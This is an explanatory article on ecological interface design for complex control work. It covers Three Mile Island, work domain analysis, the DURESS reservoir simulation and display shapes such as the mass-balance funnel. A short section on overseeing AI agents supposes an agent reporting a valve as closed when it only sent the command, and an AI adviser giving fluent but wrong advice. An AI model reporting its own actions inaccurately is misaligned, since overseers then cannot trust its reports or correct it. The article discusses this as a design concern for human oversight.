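# Display and interface design for complex work: making system information and AI recommendations usable

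## What a display for complex work has to do

Display and interface design for complex work is the branch of human factors engineering that deals with the screens, meters, alarms and controls people use to run systems they cannot observe directly. The usual examples are nuclear power plants, air traffic control centres and intensive care units, and a recent one is groups of AI agents working through long tasks. The subject belongs to cognitive systems engineering, the study and design of systems in which people and machines together do cognitive work such as monitoring, diagnosing and planning.

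Within that field, ecological interface design is a method of analysing the limits and relations that govern the work and showing them directly on the display. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set it out in a series of papers between 1989 and 1992. It grew out of research on reactor safety that Rasmussen's employer, the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, had begun in the 1960s. The word "ecological" refers to the psychologist James Gibson's study of perception as a relation between an animal and its surroundings, not to environmental protection.

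### Why operators depend on the display

Operators cannot directly see the heat cycle of a power plant or the other properties that matter for running it, so the control room has to display them. *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1990) describes three other things that make this kind of work hard. Events unfold slowly, so an operator cannot steer by constant small corrections, as a driver does. Because the parts are tightly coupled, a single action or fault can spread along several paths, which makes effects hard to predict and causes hard to trace. Automatic controllers do most of the regulating, so the operator mostly watches, but has to take over when something breaks and the normal procedures no longer apply.

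People also rely on displays more than they should. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) collected evidence of this in *Ecological Interface Design*. In an experiment by Erik Hollnagel, control engineers tended to treat an industrial process as if its physical layout matched the drawing on the screen. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people diagrams of the possible causes of a failure with some causes left out, and their subjects largely ignored the missing ones. Explicitly telling them to think about what was missing reduced the effect but did not remove it, and technical experts did no better than novices. In Smith's study of management decisions, people with a deliberately incomplete diagram performed worse than people with no diagram at all. Leaving something off a display is therefore riskier than it seems, because the operator may stop thinking about it too.

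### One sensor, one indicator

In a traditional control room, each sensor has its own meter on the wall. The meters show only what the sensors measure directly.

To show what is wrong with this, Vicente and Rasmussen imagined applying it to tying a shoe. The person cannot touch the laces or see the shoe. They must type commands to two robotic arms and rely on 15 meters, which give the x, y and z coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. The meters locate everything, but the task is close to impossible. If a lace snapped, no meter would show this directly, and the person would have to infer it from an odd pattern among the coordinates.

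The example is an exaggeration, as its inventors admit, and a power plant would be hard to run with any display, but they argue that the interface makes it harder. They explain this with a distinction that the psychologist Sverker Runeson drew between two kinds of measuring instrument. A ruler measures only length, so anyone who wants the area of a triangle has to know the formula and calculate it. A polar planimeter, which traces the outline of a flat figure, gives the area of any shape directly. Single-sensor meters are like rulers, because the operator has to know how the readings combine and then combine them, under time pressure, for every property that matters. During a fault, the displayed readings may not be enough to work out the property at all.

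Replacing the meters with computer screens does not help if each number still stands alone.

### Events nobody listed

How much the display matters depends on the kind of event the operator faces. Vicente and Rasmussen sort events by how new they are to the operator and to the designer. Familiar events happen often, so operators can handle them from experience and training. Unfamiliar but anticipated events are rare, so the operator has little practice with them, but a designer has foreseen them and supplied a procedure, an automatic controller or some other aid. Unanticipated events are new to both, so the operator has to improvise a response.

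Good ergonomics helps most with familiar events, where operators typically make slips, meaning they intend the right action but carry it out badly, for example by pressing the wrong switch. Clear labels and sensible layout reduce slips. In unanticipated events, operators typically make mistakes, meaning they intend the wrong action. Clear labels don't prevent a mistake when the operator has misunderstood what is happening.

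Designers can build a display from a list of scenarios by working out what information each event calls for and showing it. This works for anticipated events but not for unanticipated ones, because the display includes only information chosen for events on the list. Adding scenarios covers more events but still leaves out those nobody anticipated. Researchers at Risø reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents, and concluded that the errors behind them arose when people met situations that designers had not foreseen or could not have foreseen. Written procedures have the same limit. Reitsma, van Paassen and Mulder (2019) point out in *Methodology Comparison for Designing a Decision-making Support System* that nobody can write a checklist for every situation, so operators in an unanticipated event have to redefine their own tasks from what they can see of the work.

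Ecological interface design starts from the relations that hold while the system is working, rather than from a list of expected faults. These relations are constraints, such as conservation laws, capacities and rules. For example, if a tank receives ten litres of water a second and discharges eight, its contents should grow by two litres a second. If they grow by one, water is escaping or a sensor is wrong, and the operator can know this even if no one predicted where the pipe would crack. Because faults show up as broken constraints, a display that shows every variable in every constraint relevant to the system's goals gives the operator a way to notice a fault that no one anticipated.

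This argument is about what information is available, which people can still overlook or misread. The shoe example also shows an acknowledged gap in the argument. The useful clue to a broken lace would have been its tension, but a designer who never thought of tension would not have put it on the display.

### Three Mile Island

The standard case in this literature is the accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. In a reactor of that type, water circulates through the core in a loop, under enough pressure to stay liquid. A tank called the pressurizer connects to the loop and holds water at the bottom and a cushion of steam on top. That morning the pressure rose and a relief valve above the pressurizer opened, as it should have. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than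 two hours.

A lamp in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but it appeared to show that the valve had closed. No indicator gave the valve's actual position. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) lists this among the root causes in its summary of the accident, and notes that a command to close a valve does not adequately show that the valve has closed.

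The second misleading reading did more damage. Operators had no direct measure of how much water the whole loop contained, so they used the water level in the pressurizer. This normally works, because when the loop is full of liquid, a high level in the pressurizer means there is plenty of water. But as the pressure dropped, the water in the loop reached saturation, the point at which it boils, and pockets of steam formed. Because steam takes up far more room than the water it came from, the pressurizer level could stay high while the loop was running short of water.

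The emergency pumps had started automatically. The operators saw a high water level, feared that the system was filling completely, and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. This left much of the core uncovered for long periods and severely damaged it. If they had left the pumps alone, the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open.

Vicente and Rasmussen call this a procedural trap, in which people apply a rule that works in normal conditions after those conditions have ceased to hold. The pressurizer level was a valid cue only while the loop held no steam, and the control room did not clearly show when boiling began. To detect boiling, an operator had to compare pressure with temperature and know the boiling point. Meanwhile, more than 100 alarms had gone off, some instruments had gone off scale, and the printer that logged the alarms was more than two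 and a half hours behind.

Frederick, one of the operators, told Congress that "hardly any of the measurements that we have are direct indications", a remark Rasmussen later quoted. He said the instruments worked for the accidents that designers had anticipated but could lead a person to wrong inferences in other situations.

There had been warning of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, with the same rising level and falling pressure, and the operators there had also interfered with the emergency pumps. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned in an internal memorandum that at full power the core could have been uncovered. The operators at Three Mile Island heard none of this. Their training was also deficient, and the emergency procedure for a stuck-open valve did not explain that coolant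 would keep escaping until somebody shut the block valve in the same line. A better display would not have fixed all of these problems, but it might have made up for some of them, since a visible sign of boiling in the loop would have been useful even without the warning.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

*Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (Rasmussen, 1983) describes how people control their actions, which may help explain why trained people kept following the level. The three principles of ecological interface design are based on this account, which Rasmussen illustrates with one operator and one flowmeter.

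At first the operator is holding the flow at a set point, watching the needle and adjusting the valve continuously with hardly a thought, as a cyclist keeps a bicycle upright. This is skill-based behaviour, or practised movement. Then the operator closes the valve. The needle should drop to the bottom of the scale, but it stops slightly above. The operator recognises this cue and recalibrates the meter. This is rule-based behaviour, a familiar response to a familiar sign, and it doesn't require knowing why the rule works. After recalibration the needle is still too high. The operator has no other rule to apply, so begins to think about valves, pipes and where water might be going, and suspects a leak. This is knowledge-based behaviour, reasoning from a model of the system.

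The meter is the same in all three cases, but Rasmussen calls its reading a signal in the first, a sign in the second and a symbol in the third. He argues that the difference generally depends more on the person's intentions and expectations than on the form of the display. At Three Mile Island, the operators treated the pressurizer level as a sign when they needed to treat it as a symbol. Another operator, Faust, testified that the crew was still trying to determine which procedure to follow, when no procedure for the event existed.

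Reasoning is slow and effortful, and people avoid it when they can, which makes some sense. Egon Brunswik had people judge sizes either by eye or by calculation. More of those who calculated got the answer exactly right, but their answers were spread more than ten times as widely, because a mistake in reasoning can produce an error of any size. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that experienced operators, who use one interface for one process every day, are well placed to work by eye if the display lets them, though they do not conclude that perception is always better than reasoning.

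### Two questions and three principles

On this view, an interface designer must decide what information the display must contain and what form that information should take. The first decision depends mainly on the work domain, meaning the thing being controlled, with its purposes, laws and parts, described apart from any particular task or user, and the second depends mainly on people. Ecological interface design offers three principles for making these decisions, one for each kind of behaviour.

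1. For skills, let operators act directly on the objects they see, by pointing and dragging instead of typing commands. Small visual elements should group into larger ones in the same way that small movements group into practised routines.
2. For rules, tie each cue on the display to a constraint of the work domain, consistently and one to one. A person who responds to the cue is then responding to the real state of the system, in unusual conditions as well as ordinary ones.
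3. For knowledge, show the work domain as an abstraction hierarchy, a description at several levels from its purposes down to its physical parts. The operator can then reason with the model on the screen instead of holding it all in memory.

The second principle bears most directly on the pressurizer. Operators will use cues whatever the designer does, so the designer has to supply cues that stay accurate. A display that made saturation visible would have let the crew keep working by eye and still be right.

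All three principles have to hold in the same display, because operators move between the three kinds of behaviour within one task. A display should support reasoning when operators need it, without forcing them to reason when looking is enough. Vicente and Rasmussen raise the possibility that a picture that is easier to read at a glance could be worse for solving problems. In that case they would favour problem solving, because the danger is greatest there.

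Rasmussen and Vicente (1989), in *Coping with human errors through system design*, regard many errors as a by-product of how people learn and adapt. They do not expect to eliminate error, and want interfaces that help operators recover from its effects. Their principles are deliberately abstract and leave the designer a good deal to work out, starting with the analysis of the domain.

### Where other methods start

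Ecological interface design is one of a group of related approaches, and most real projects borrow from several. In task-based design, an analyst breaks the operator's job into steps and builds the display around them. This suits work that follows procedures, but a display optimised for one sequence of steps may hinder every other sequence. User-centred design starts from users' preferences and limits, and designers test early versions with them. This catches much that an analyst would miss, but users of a very complex system may not know all the relations that govern it, so they cannot ask for a display that shows the missing ones.

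Another tradition starts from situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) gives Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. At Three Mile Island, this would have meant noticing that pressure was falling while the pressurizer level rose, understanding that the loop was losing coolant, and foreseeing that the core would be uncovered. Designers in this tradition work out what each role needs at each level and build the display to supply it. Researchers can also measure situation awareness, which makes it useful for testing.

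This tradition is closely related to the ecological one, though the two fit together a little awkwardly. *Designing for Situation Awareness*, a paper on displays for pilots and air traffic controllers, observes that much research examines what the operator is aware of, but little examines the situation the operator should be aware of. The ecological approach starts with that situation. This seems the right order, since a list of what operators need to know can be no better than the understanding of the system it is based on.

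Flach, Vicente and colleagues (1998), in *An Ecological Approach to Interface Design*, go further and argue that the ecological approach supplies the overall frame, with the other approaches supporting it. The group includes the approach's founders, so their claim deserves some caution. Tests suggest that different approaches suit different situations. When Burns, Jamieson and colleagues put licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, ecological displays had the advantage in events the plant's design had not allowed for. They had no advantage where procedures were available, and the researchers recommend adding task-based displays for that work. Practitioners also combine approaches. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator, covers task analysis, usability and support for situation awareness in one document.

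### When the display also carries advice

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and either advises a person or acts itself. Once its output appears on the display, the operator must judge both the state of the plant and whether the agent's advice is sound. An operator may read the plant correctly and still reject good advice, which is underreliance, or accept bad advice, which is overreliance.

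*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, uses air traffic control as a worked example. The controllers watch the AI's conflict alerts and its predictions of where aircraft will go. They compare these with flight strips, the slips that record each flight, and with alerts from ground staff, and treat a discrepancy as a possible AI error. To make this check, the controllers need information other than the AI's output.

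The same requirement follows from Three Mile Island. An AI adviser that judged the amount of coolant by the pressurizer level, as the crew did, would have recommended cutting the pumps, perhaps with a fluent explanation. An operator who saw only the recommendation and the level would have found that they agreed. A display of the boiling in the loop would have exposed the error in both. An AI agent that acts on its own also brings back the problem of the valve lamp, because its report that it has closed a valve may be evidence only that it sent the command.

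An operator working with an AI agent still needs to see as much of the work domain as before, and has more to keep track of. The National Academies say that overseeing an AI requires awareness of the AI itself, including its status, its present and projected performance and the information it has. Endsley (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, distinguishes awareness of the task, of the agent and of the teamwork between human and agent. All of this has to share one screen and the operator's attention. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that AI support can also lead the people who are supposed to make the final decision to rely on it too much, lose situation awareness and lose skill.

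## Working out what information the display must carry

To decide what a display should contain, a designer first has to describe the work domain and find its constraints. Designers can do this with work domain analysis, and can also use it to derive a list of variables to show. It is the first phase of cognitive work analysis, a framework whose later phases deal with tasks, strategies, the division of work and the skills workers need.

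For a long time, people learned the procedure mainly from those who had invented it. Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005), in *Work Domain Analysis*, wrote it down in nine steps after using it on military aircraft projects in Australia. For interface design, the essential steps are these:

1. Draw the boundary of the system.
2. Describe the system at each level of the abstraction hierarchy, from its purposes to its physical parts.
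3. Split wholes into parts.
4. Draw the means-ends links between levels.
5. Turn each constraint into the variables that have to appear on the display.
6. Check that a sensor can measure each variable, or that a computer can calculate it.

Analysts rarely finish in one pass. A missing link at step 4 often sends them back to step 2.

### DURESS and its boundary

The standard worked example is DURESS (dual reservoir system simulation), a small simulated plant that Vicente and Rasmussen used to demonstrate their method. Two streams of feedwater supply two reservoirs. Each stream has a pump, a main valve and two branch valves, one for each reservoir. Each reservoir has a heater. The operator therefore sets two pumps, six valves and two heaters.

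The operator has to keep one reservoir at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C, and draw enough water from each to meet changing external demand. Every control acts with a delay. Heating a reservoir while it is empty or letting it overflow damages it.

The boundary of DURESS is easy to draw. It includes the streams, heaters and reservoirs but not the users of the water. The analysis treats their demand as a requirement that the operator cannot change.

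The boundary is harder to set for real systems. Naikar and colleagues cite Rasmussen's advice to put it where the things inside affect one another strongly but affect things outside only weakly. This works for a nuclear plant, which is almost a closed system, but a naval vessel is so open to its surroundings that analysts have found its boundary very difficult to define. In such cases, they have to choose the boundary partly based on the study's purpose and budget.

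An analysis with its boundary in the wrong place can miss the cause of a problem. Müller, Kessler and colleagues (2021), in *Data in context*, describe a machine that packages chocolate bars and often stops. Some causes lie upstream, in the settings of the moulding unit and the shape of the bars it produces, but operators in such plants often receive no data from earlier production steps. If an analyst drew the boundary around the packaging machine, the display would omit those data too.

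### Five levels of description

The abstraction hierarchy describes the same plant five times, each time in different terms.

| Level | What it describes | In DURESS |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Two reservoirs at their set temperatures, with enough water to meet demand |
| Abstract function | The flows and balances on which the purposes depend | Water entering, stored and leaving; energy entering, stored and leaving |
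| Generalised function | The general functions that produce those flows | Supplying, storing and removing water; heating, cooling and storing heat |
| Physical function | The components, their settings and their connections | Pumps, valves, heaters and reservoirs |
| Physical form | The location and appearance of the components | The layout of the plant |

Five levels have worked well for industrial processes, but other domains may need more or fewer.

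A conventional screen for DURESS would be a diagram of the pipework marked with valve settings, temperatures and water levels. Vicente and Rasmussen point out that this covers the top level and the bottom two, but leaves out abstract and generalised function. The operator can see what the plant should achieve and how its parts are set, but has to work out the flows and balances that connect the two. Operators need those flows and balances to plan a change or explain a fault.

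### Parts and links

Splitting a system into parts is different from moving between levels of abstraction, though the two are easy to confuse. Feedwater stream A consists of a pump and three valves, which is a part-whole relation. It is also a means of supplying water, which is a means-ends relation. Naikar and colleagues recommend separating the two on a grid, with levels of abstraction down the side and the whole system, subsystems and components across the top. Analysts need not fill every cell. The cells along the diagonal usually matter most, because people tend to think about purposes when they consider the whole system and about physical detail when they consider a component.

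To check a means-ends link, the analyst asks "why?" going up and "how?" going down. In DURESS, the heater is there to supply heat, and the heat maintains the energy in the reservoir, which maintains the temperature. By following the same links down from the temperature goal, the analyst can find everything that affects the temperature. An item may have several links in each direction.

The links in the hierarchy connect things, not actions. In an example that Naikar and colleagues adapt from Vicente, a fireplace is a means of keeping a house warm and belongs in the hierarchy, while lighting the fire is an action and belongs in a task analysis. Leaving actions out makes the description independent of any one way of doing the work.

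### Three couplings in DURESS

Once the links are in place, they show where a change made for one purpose will disturb another. DURESS has three such couplings.

**Temperature depends on volume.** The water's temperature reflects its energy per unit of mass, so the temperature goal links to both the energy balance and the mass balance, while the volume goal links only to the mass balance. Changing the volume can therefore disturb the temperature, but changing the heating does not affect the volume, so it makes sense to settle the volume first. In an experiment by Moray, Lootsteen and Pajak on a similar system, most people discovered this strategy, but only after 12 trials.

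Each feedwater stream carries both mass and energy. Incoming water adds to the reservoir's volume and cools it. An operator who opens a valve to meet a rise in demand changes both the mass and energy balances with one control.

Both streams can feed both reservoirs, so an operator who adjusts the pump or main valve of stream A to help reservoir 1 may also change the flow to reservoir 2.

The first coupling follows from what temperature is, and nobody can remove it while the operator has to control both temperature and volume. The other two come from choices about the equipment. Giving each reservoir its own stream would remove the third, but then a blocked pump would cut off a reservoir completely, whereas in the current design the operator can reroute water from the other stream. A display designer usually has to accept such choices, but can at least show an operator who changes one quantity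 how that affects the others.

### From constraints to variables

To turn the analysis into a display specification, the designer lists every variable in each constraint. The table below shows the main ones for DURESS. Because DURESS is a simulation, it can supply every value, so the last column shows how a designer might obtain them in a real plant.

| Constraint | Variables to show | Where they come from |
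|---|---|---|
| Volume changes by inflow minus outflow | Inflow from each stream, outflow, volume | Flow and level sensors |
| Stored energy changes by energy in minus energy out | Energy from the feedwater and from the heater, energy leaving, energy stored | Heater power from a meter; the rest calculated from flows, temperatures and volume |
| Temperature depends on stored energy and volume | Temperature, stored energy, volume | Temperature and level sensors; energy calculated |
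| A stream's main flow equals the sum of its branch flows | Main flow and both branch flows | Flow sensors |
| Flow through a valve depends on its setting and on the pump | Valve setting, pump state, flow | Position, pump and flow sensors |
| The plant must meet its goals | Target temperatures with their limits, demand, actual values | Operating requirements and sensors |

The valve setting should come from a sensor on the valve. The lamp at Three Mile Island reported the command instead.

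No probe can measure the energy stored in a reservoir, but a computer can calculate it from the volume and temperature. The displayed values will then always satisfy the equation relating these three quantities, so checking that equation cannot reveal a fault. The energy balance still can, because it also uses the heater and flow readings. A designer should therefore record how each value was obtained and check that enough independent measurements remain to test the constraints that matter.

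The result is a list of the information the display must carry and the relations between the items. Choosing shapes to represent those relations is a separate task. For example, a funnel can show whether a reservoir is filling or emptying.

### Why an unforeseen fault still shows

A fault changes the plant, so at least one relation that normally holds no longer does, as in the earlier example of the leaking tank. The designer has to know the relation but does not need to have anticipated the fault.

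When a reservoir leaks, the law of conservation of mass still holds, but the displayed balance no longer adds up because it omits the water lost through the leak. The size of the discrepancy therefore also indicates the size of the leak.

A single missing variable can hide the discrepancy. If the display showed inflow and volume but not outflow, a falling volume could mean either a leak or heavy demand.

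Relations that share a variable help the operator locate a fault. Suppose the flow sensor on the branch from stream A to reservoir 1 reads two units too high. Reservoir 1 will seem to be leaking. But the measured branch flows in stream A will also add up to more than the main flow, which a leak would not cause. The operator can tell a bad sensor from a real leak because the analyst split the stream into its main and branch flows and included the balance between them.

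The operator can then use the links between levels to guide the search. If the temperature of reservoir 1 drifts while its volume stays steady, the operator can check the energy balance to see whether the energy coming in or going out has changed, then follow the link down to the heater or the feedwater. If a branch valve is open but has no flow, something is blocking it, and the links show that the other stream can supply the same reservoir.

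People do seem to search like this. Vicente and Rasmussen cite studies in which researchers recorded nuclear operators, equipment repairers, programmers and chess players solving problems, and could map what they did onto an abstraction hierarchy. Most of the problem solvers started at a high level and worked down. This shows that the hierarchy fits how people reason. Vicente and Rasmussen say that the research on expert knowledge does not establish the stronger claim that experts have such a hierarchy in their heads.

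The principle also works without an operator. Randall Davis wrote a program that found faults in electronic circuits by comparing their behaviour with what a working circuit should do, without using a list of faults. Control engineers build automatic fault detectors on a similar basis. In ecological interface design, the operator diagnoses the fault from a comparison the computer supplies.

Displays built from the relations in DURESS will still miss some faults. For example, a crack that has not begun to leak disturbs none of those relations.

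### When another analysis is the better choice

Work domain analysis identifies everything an operator might need but reveals little about what the operator needs at a given moment. Several other methods are better for identifying those immediate needs.

In **hierarchical task analysis**, an analyst breaks a task into subtasks and records when and in what order people do them. For starting up DURESS, this would give the order in which to operate the valves, pumps and heaters, and the readings to check at each stage. The method is well suited to work that follows procedures, and to writing checklists or training people to use them. But it covers only the situations the analyst has observed or thought of. In an example from Naikar and colleagues, someone who watches the residents of a house will record that they come in through the front door, but may never learn that they climb through a window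 when they forget their keys. An analyst who maps the doors and windows will identify both routes.

The **operator function model**, developed by Mitchell and Miller, describes the operator's job as a network that runs from control functions down through subfunctions and tasks to single actions. It allows several routes to the same result and specifies when an operator would move from one function to another, so a computer can use it to select the data that matter for the current function. Its developers applied it to a manufacturing system and a satellite control centre, where operators must pick a few relevant items out of a large pool of data. Mitchell and Saisi say that it covers normal operation and predictable faults, while Rasmussen's approach is mainly about novel situations. Both sides describe the division this way, so it is probably fair.

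**Goal-directed task analysis** comes from Mica Endsley's work on situation awareness. The analyst interviews experienced operators about their goals, the decisions each goal involves, and what they need to perceive, understand and predict to make those decisions. For the goal of keeping reservoir 1 at 40 °C, an operator might want to know how soon the temperature will leave its limits. This is useful to display, and a model of the plant's structure would not reveal it so directly. The method also suits teams, because people in different roles have different goals. Its results depend on what the experts know and can put into words.

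The **decision ladder** is Rasmussen's chart of the steps in a decision: noticing that something needs attention, gathering information, identifying the state of the system, weighing goals, choosing a target state, and planning and carrying out the action. Experienced people skip steps. An operator who sees an open valve with no flow may start rerouting water at once, without weighing the goals. An analyst can mark these shortcuts on the ladder to find out which cue each one depends on, and the designer can check that the cue is reliable. The ladder belongs to the second phase of cognitive work analysis, so it normally follows work domain analysis instead of replacing it.

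If the worst that can happen is a mistake in a known procedure, task analysis alone may be enough, and it will probably cost less. If unforeseen events are a serious threat, work domain analysis should come first. Most control rooms face both risks, so it makes sense to use work domain analysis to decide what information must be available and task analysis to decide what should be prominent and when.

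### Limits of the analysis

The most basic limit is the designer's knowledge. Vicente and Rasmussen concede that designers cannot include constraints they do not know about in an abstraction hierarchy. Asking workers helps only partly because, as Naikar and colleagues note, work in long-established systems has settled into routines, and people may no longer think about the constraints behind them. They may even explain their habits with reasons that were never the real ones. Analysts should therefore also talk to engineers and managers and read accident reports, since these sources are more likely to reveal the constraints.

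Analysts can test the finished model on cases they did not use to build it. Naikar and colleagues describe a 2001 test of a command-and-control model that analysts had built without seeing the training scenario used in the test. Naval operators worked through the scenario and marked the parts of the model they used at each step. The model covered, in some way, every constraint the operators mentioned. This is encouraging, but a training scenario contains only events that somebody foresaw, so the test does not show whether the model covers unforeseen ones.

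Sensors set another limit. Real readings are noisy and the model of the plant is never exact, so the readings will not quite satisfy the constraints even when nothing is wrong. A leak smaller than this normal variation will not stand out. In 1992 Vicente and Rasmussen left the question of how well people cope with such uncertainty to future experiments.

Some quantities have no sensor. Engineers can sometimes calculate them, as they have done for a tank whose measured level at first moves in the wrong direction after a change. Müller and colleagues point out that in other cases only a person standing at the machine can perceive the state of the process. The display should then let that person enter what they observe, or at least show that the information is missing, because people tend to forget what a display leaves out.

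The analysis also takes a lot of time, even for experts. Naikar and colleagues recommend narrowing the boundary when money is short, or stopping after a first version built from existing documents. Reusing a model spreads the work over several tasks. Their group used one model of an airborne early warning aircraft to compare design proposals, design the crew and plan the testing. The full procedure is hard to justify for a small system with few surprises.

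Finally, two analysts may produce different models of the same system, though there is little evidence on this. In *Validating Methods in Cognitive Engineering*, researchers who had separately modelled two similar naval vessels compared their models and found them alike in scope and content. Burns, Bisantz and Roth (2004), in *Lessons from a comparison of work domain models*, likewise found similar content in independent models of two command-and-control settings. But both studies compared models of different systems, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference came from the analysts. A proper test would have several people model the same system independently.

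Researchers also disagree about the method itself. Vicente keeps activity out of the model, while many of Rasmussen's examples seem to include it. In *Ecological interface design two decades on*, McIlroy and Stanton (2015) found that designers had applied ecological interface design in widely varying ways, and that 40% of the applications reviewed did not cite the account of skills, rules and knowledge that the approach is based on.

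Vicente and Rasmussen argue that designers should judge a display's content by analysis and use experiments to settle its form. That is reasonable for DURESS, where everyone accepts the conservation of mass, but less convincing where competent analysts could disagree about the constraints.

### Work governed by intentions

Such disagreement is more likely where people's intentions and rules shape the work more than physics does. Naikar and colleagues, following Rasmussen, place systems on a scale. Power plants are at one end, because natural laws largely determine what they do. Hospitals and offices are in the middle. Their equipment obeys physical laws, but nobody could predict what a ward will do from its equipment alone, because so much depends on policies, professional habits and staff judgement. Public websites are at the far end, because each visitor arrives with a different purpose.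 These systems may be impossible to model except in very general terms.

The levels need some adapting. Naikar and colleagues call the second level "values and priority measures", meaning the criteria by which people judge whether they are achieving their purposes. In a hospital, these might include patient safety, waiting times and cost. The links between the levels are still useful because they show which staff, rooms and equipment can serve which ends, and what could replace those resources.

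The argument about faults carries over less well, because people can break rules but physical systems cannot break laws such as the conservation of mass. A nurse, for example, may have a very good reason to break a rule. A broken rule on a display is a reason to ask what is going on, but it is much weaker evidence that something has failed than an apparent violation of a physical law.

Bennett and Flach (2019) reviewed more than thirty years of ecological interface design and found that it had markedly improved performance in domains driven by physical laws, but that researchers had largely ignored domains driven by intentions, such as information retrieval. Vicente and Rasmussen mention an early library search system built on similar ideas. Its users liked it very much, though Vicente and Rasmussen regard this as anecdotal. *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (2025) used a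 five-level means-ends analysis to study how children use conversational agents. The method is still largely untested in these domains, so there is little evidence on whether it works there.

Software combines both kinds of constraint. For example, an abstraction hierarchy for an AI agent's programming task would include dependencies between files, which are almost as strict as physical laws, and the wishes of whoever set the task, which are less strict.

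A simpler case is ggplot2, a package for drawing charts in the programming language R. *Examining the Interface Design of Tidyverse* (Tanaka, 2025) describes its work domain as a "grammar of graphics", a theory that builds every chart from the same elements, such as data, scales, coordinates and geometric shapes. The package's commands are named after these elements, so users can combine them into charts that have no ready-made template. It also warns users when it leaves out data points with missing values, whereas older R tools drop them silently. In effect, the warning reports a violation of the constraint that every data point should appear in the chart.

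Many ggplot2 users wanted something more like a set of recipes than a full grammar. The developers offered a shortcut command for quick plots but later deprecated it in favour of the grammar. Tanaka takes this as a sign that ggplot2 is closer to ecological than to user-centred design, and notes that it has been among the ten most downloaded R packages for over a decade. But popularity can have many causes, and Tanaka is interpreting the design after the fact. Nobody has shown that a formal work domain analysis would have led to the same package.

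## Giving the information a visual form

The analysis produces a list of variables and the equations that connect them. The designer then finds a shape for each equation, so that a change in the shape always means a change in the plant. Vicente and Rasmussen did this in DURESS for the mass and energy balances and for the equation that determines a reservoir's temperature.

### The mass balance as a funnel

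The volume V of water in a reservoir changes at this rate:

dV/dt = (inflow − outflow) / density

Inflow and outflow are in kilograms per second, and the density of water is about 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre.

The length of the bar at the top of the display shows the inflow, and the length of the bar at the bottom shows the outflow. The bars line up at one end, and a line joins their other ends. The height of the figure stands for the density, which is constant. The horizontal distance the line covers, divided by that height, is therefore the rate at which the volume changes.

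Suppose 10 kilograms of water enter each second and 8 leave. The top bar is longer than the bottom one, so the line leans outward like the side of a funnel, and the volume grows by 0.002 cubic metres, or 2 litres, a second. At that rate, a reservoir holding 0.5 cubic metres will hold 0.6 after 50 seconds. If the operator cuts the inflow to 8, the line becomes vertical and the level stops rising. If demand then raises the outflow to 12, the bottom bar becomes longer than the top one, the line leans the other way, and the reservoir loses 4 litres a second.

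The operator sees the difference between the flows without subtracting one from the other. The line leans as soon as the flows change, while the level may take some time to move noticeably. If there is a leak, the line may lean towards filling while the level stays the same.

A second figure of the same kind shows the energy balance. Its top bar has a light part for energy arriving with the feedwater and a dark part for energy from the heater.

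### Temperature as a reflection

The temperature T depends on the stored energy E and the volume:

T = E / (V × density × specific heat)

The specific heat of water is about 4.186 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, and E is the energy stored above 0 °C.

Vicente and Rasmussen drew this relation between the two balances. A horizontal line runs from the current value on the energy scale to a thick diagonal, then turns straight down to the temperature scale. A short arm with a ball on its end moves up and down with the water level, and the diagonal always touches the ball, so it gets steeper as the level rises. The diagonal's slope represents V × density × specific heat, where V is the volume of water. This is the energy needed to warm the whole reservoir by one degree.

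An operator who raises the volume of the 40 °C reservoir would see the following:

1. At the start, the reservoir holds 0.5 cubic metres at 40 °C. Warming it by one degree takes 2,093 kJ, so it stores about 83,700 kJ. The energy line meets the diagonal directly above 40 on the temperature scale.
2. The operator opens a valve. The side of the mass funnel leans outward and the level starts to climb. Suppose the energy coming in just replaces the energy going out. The side of the energy funnel then stays upright, and the energy line stays at the same height.
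3. By the time the volume reaches 0.6 cubic metres, the diagonal has steepened to 2,512 kJ per degree. The energy line now comes down at 83,700/2,512, or about 33 °C, well short of the target.
4. The operator turns up the heater. The dark part of the energy bar grows, the energy funnel leans outward, and the energy line climbs until it again comes down at 40. The reservoir then stores about 100,500 kJ, a fifth more than at the start.

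When the temperature drifts unexpectedly, the operator can use the diagonal to decide which balance to check first. If the diagonal has moved, the cause is in the mass balance; otherwise, it is in the energy balance.

The diagonal stays still when the volume is steady, so the display also shows why it helps to settle the volume before the temperature. In 1990, Vicente and Rasmussen predicted that operators would discover this strategy sooner with the display than without it.

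Few people would understand the reflecting diagonal at first sight, but it was meant for trained operators who use the display every day. Vicente and Rasmussen called the design a prototype and said its form would probably improve with testing.

### Emergent features

The lean of the funnel's side is an emergent feature, a visual property that arises from several display elements together. It appears when a line joins the two flow bars, and it represents the difference between the flows, which is what the operator most needs to know.

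Symmetry can work in the same way. *Flying under pressure* (Allsop, Gray and colleagues, 2017) describes an early display that combined 100 sensor values from a nuclear plant into one octagon. A growing distortion meant that something was going wrong. An operator can spot a lopsided octagon much faster than one odd reading among 100. But the octagon is regular only because the designer scaled the values to make it so. The shape can reveal a departure from normal without showing, as the funnel does, how one quantity affects another.

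Designers use several overlapping terms for such displays. In an **object display**, several values form the dimensions of one shape. For example, a rectangle's width could show how long a pump has run and its height could show the flow rate, so its area would show the total volume pumped. In a **configural display**, the elements form a pattern but can still be read individually. The DURESS funnel fits both descriptions. An **integral display** shows only the combined result, such as a single risk score.

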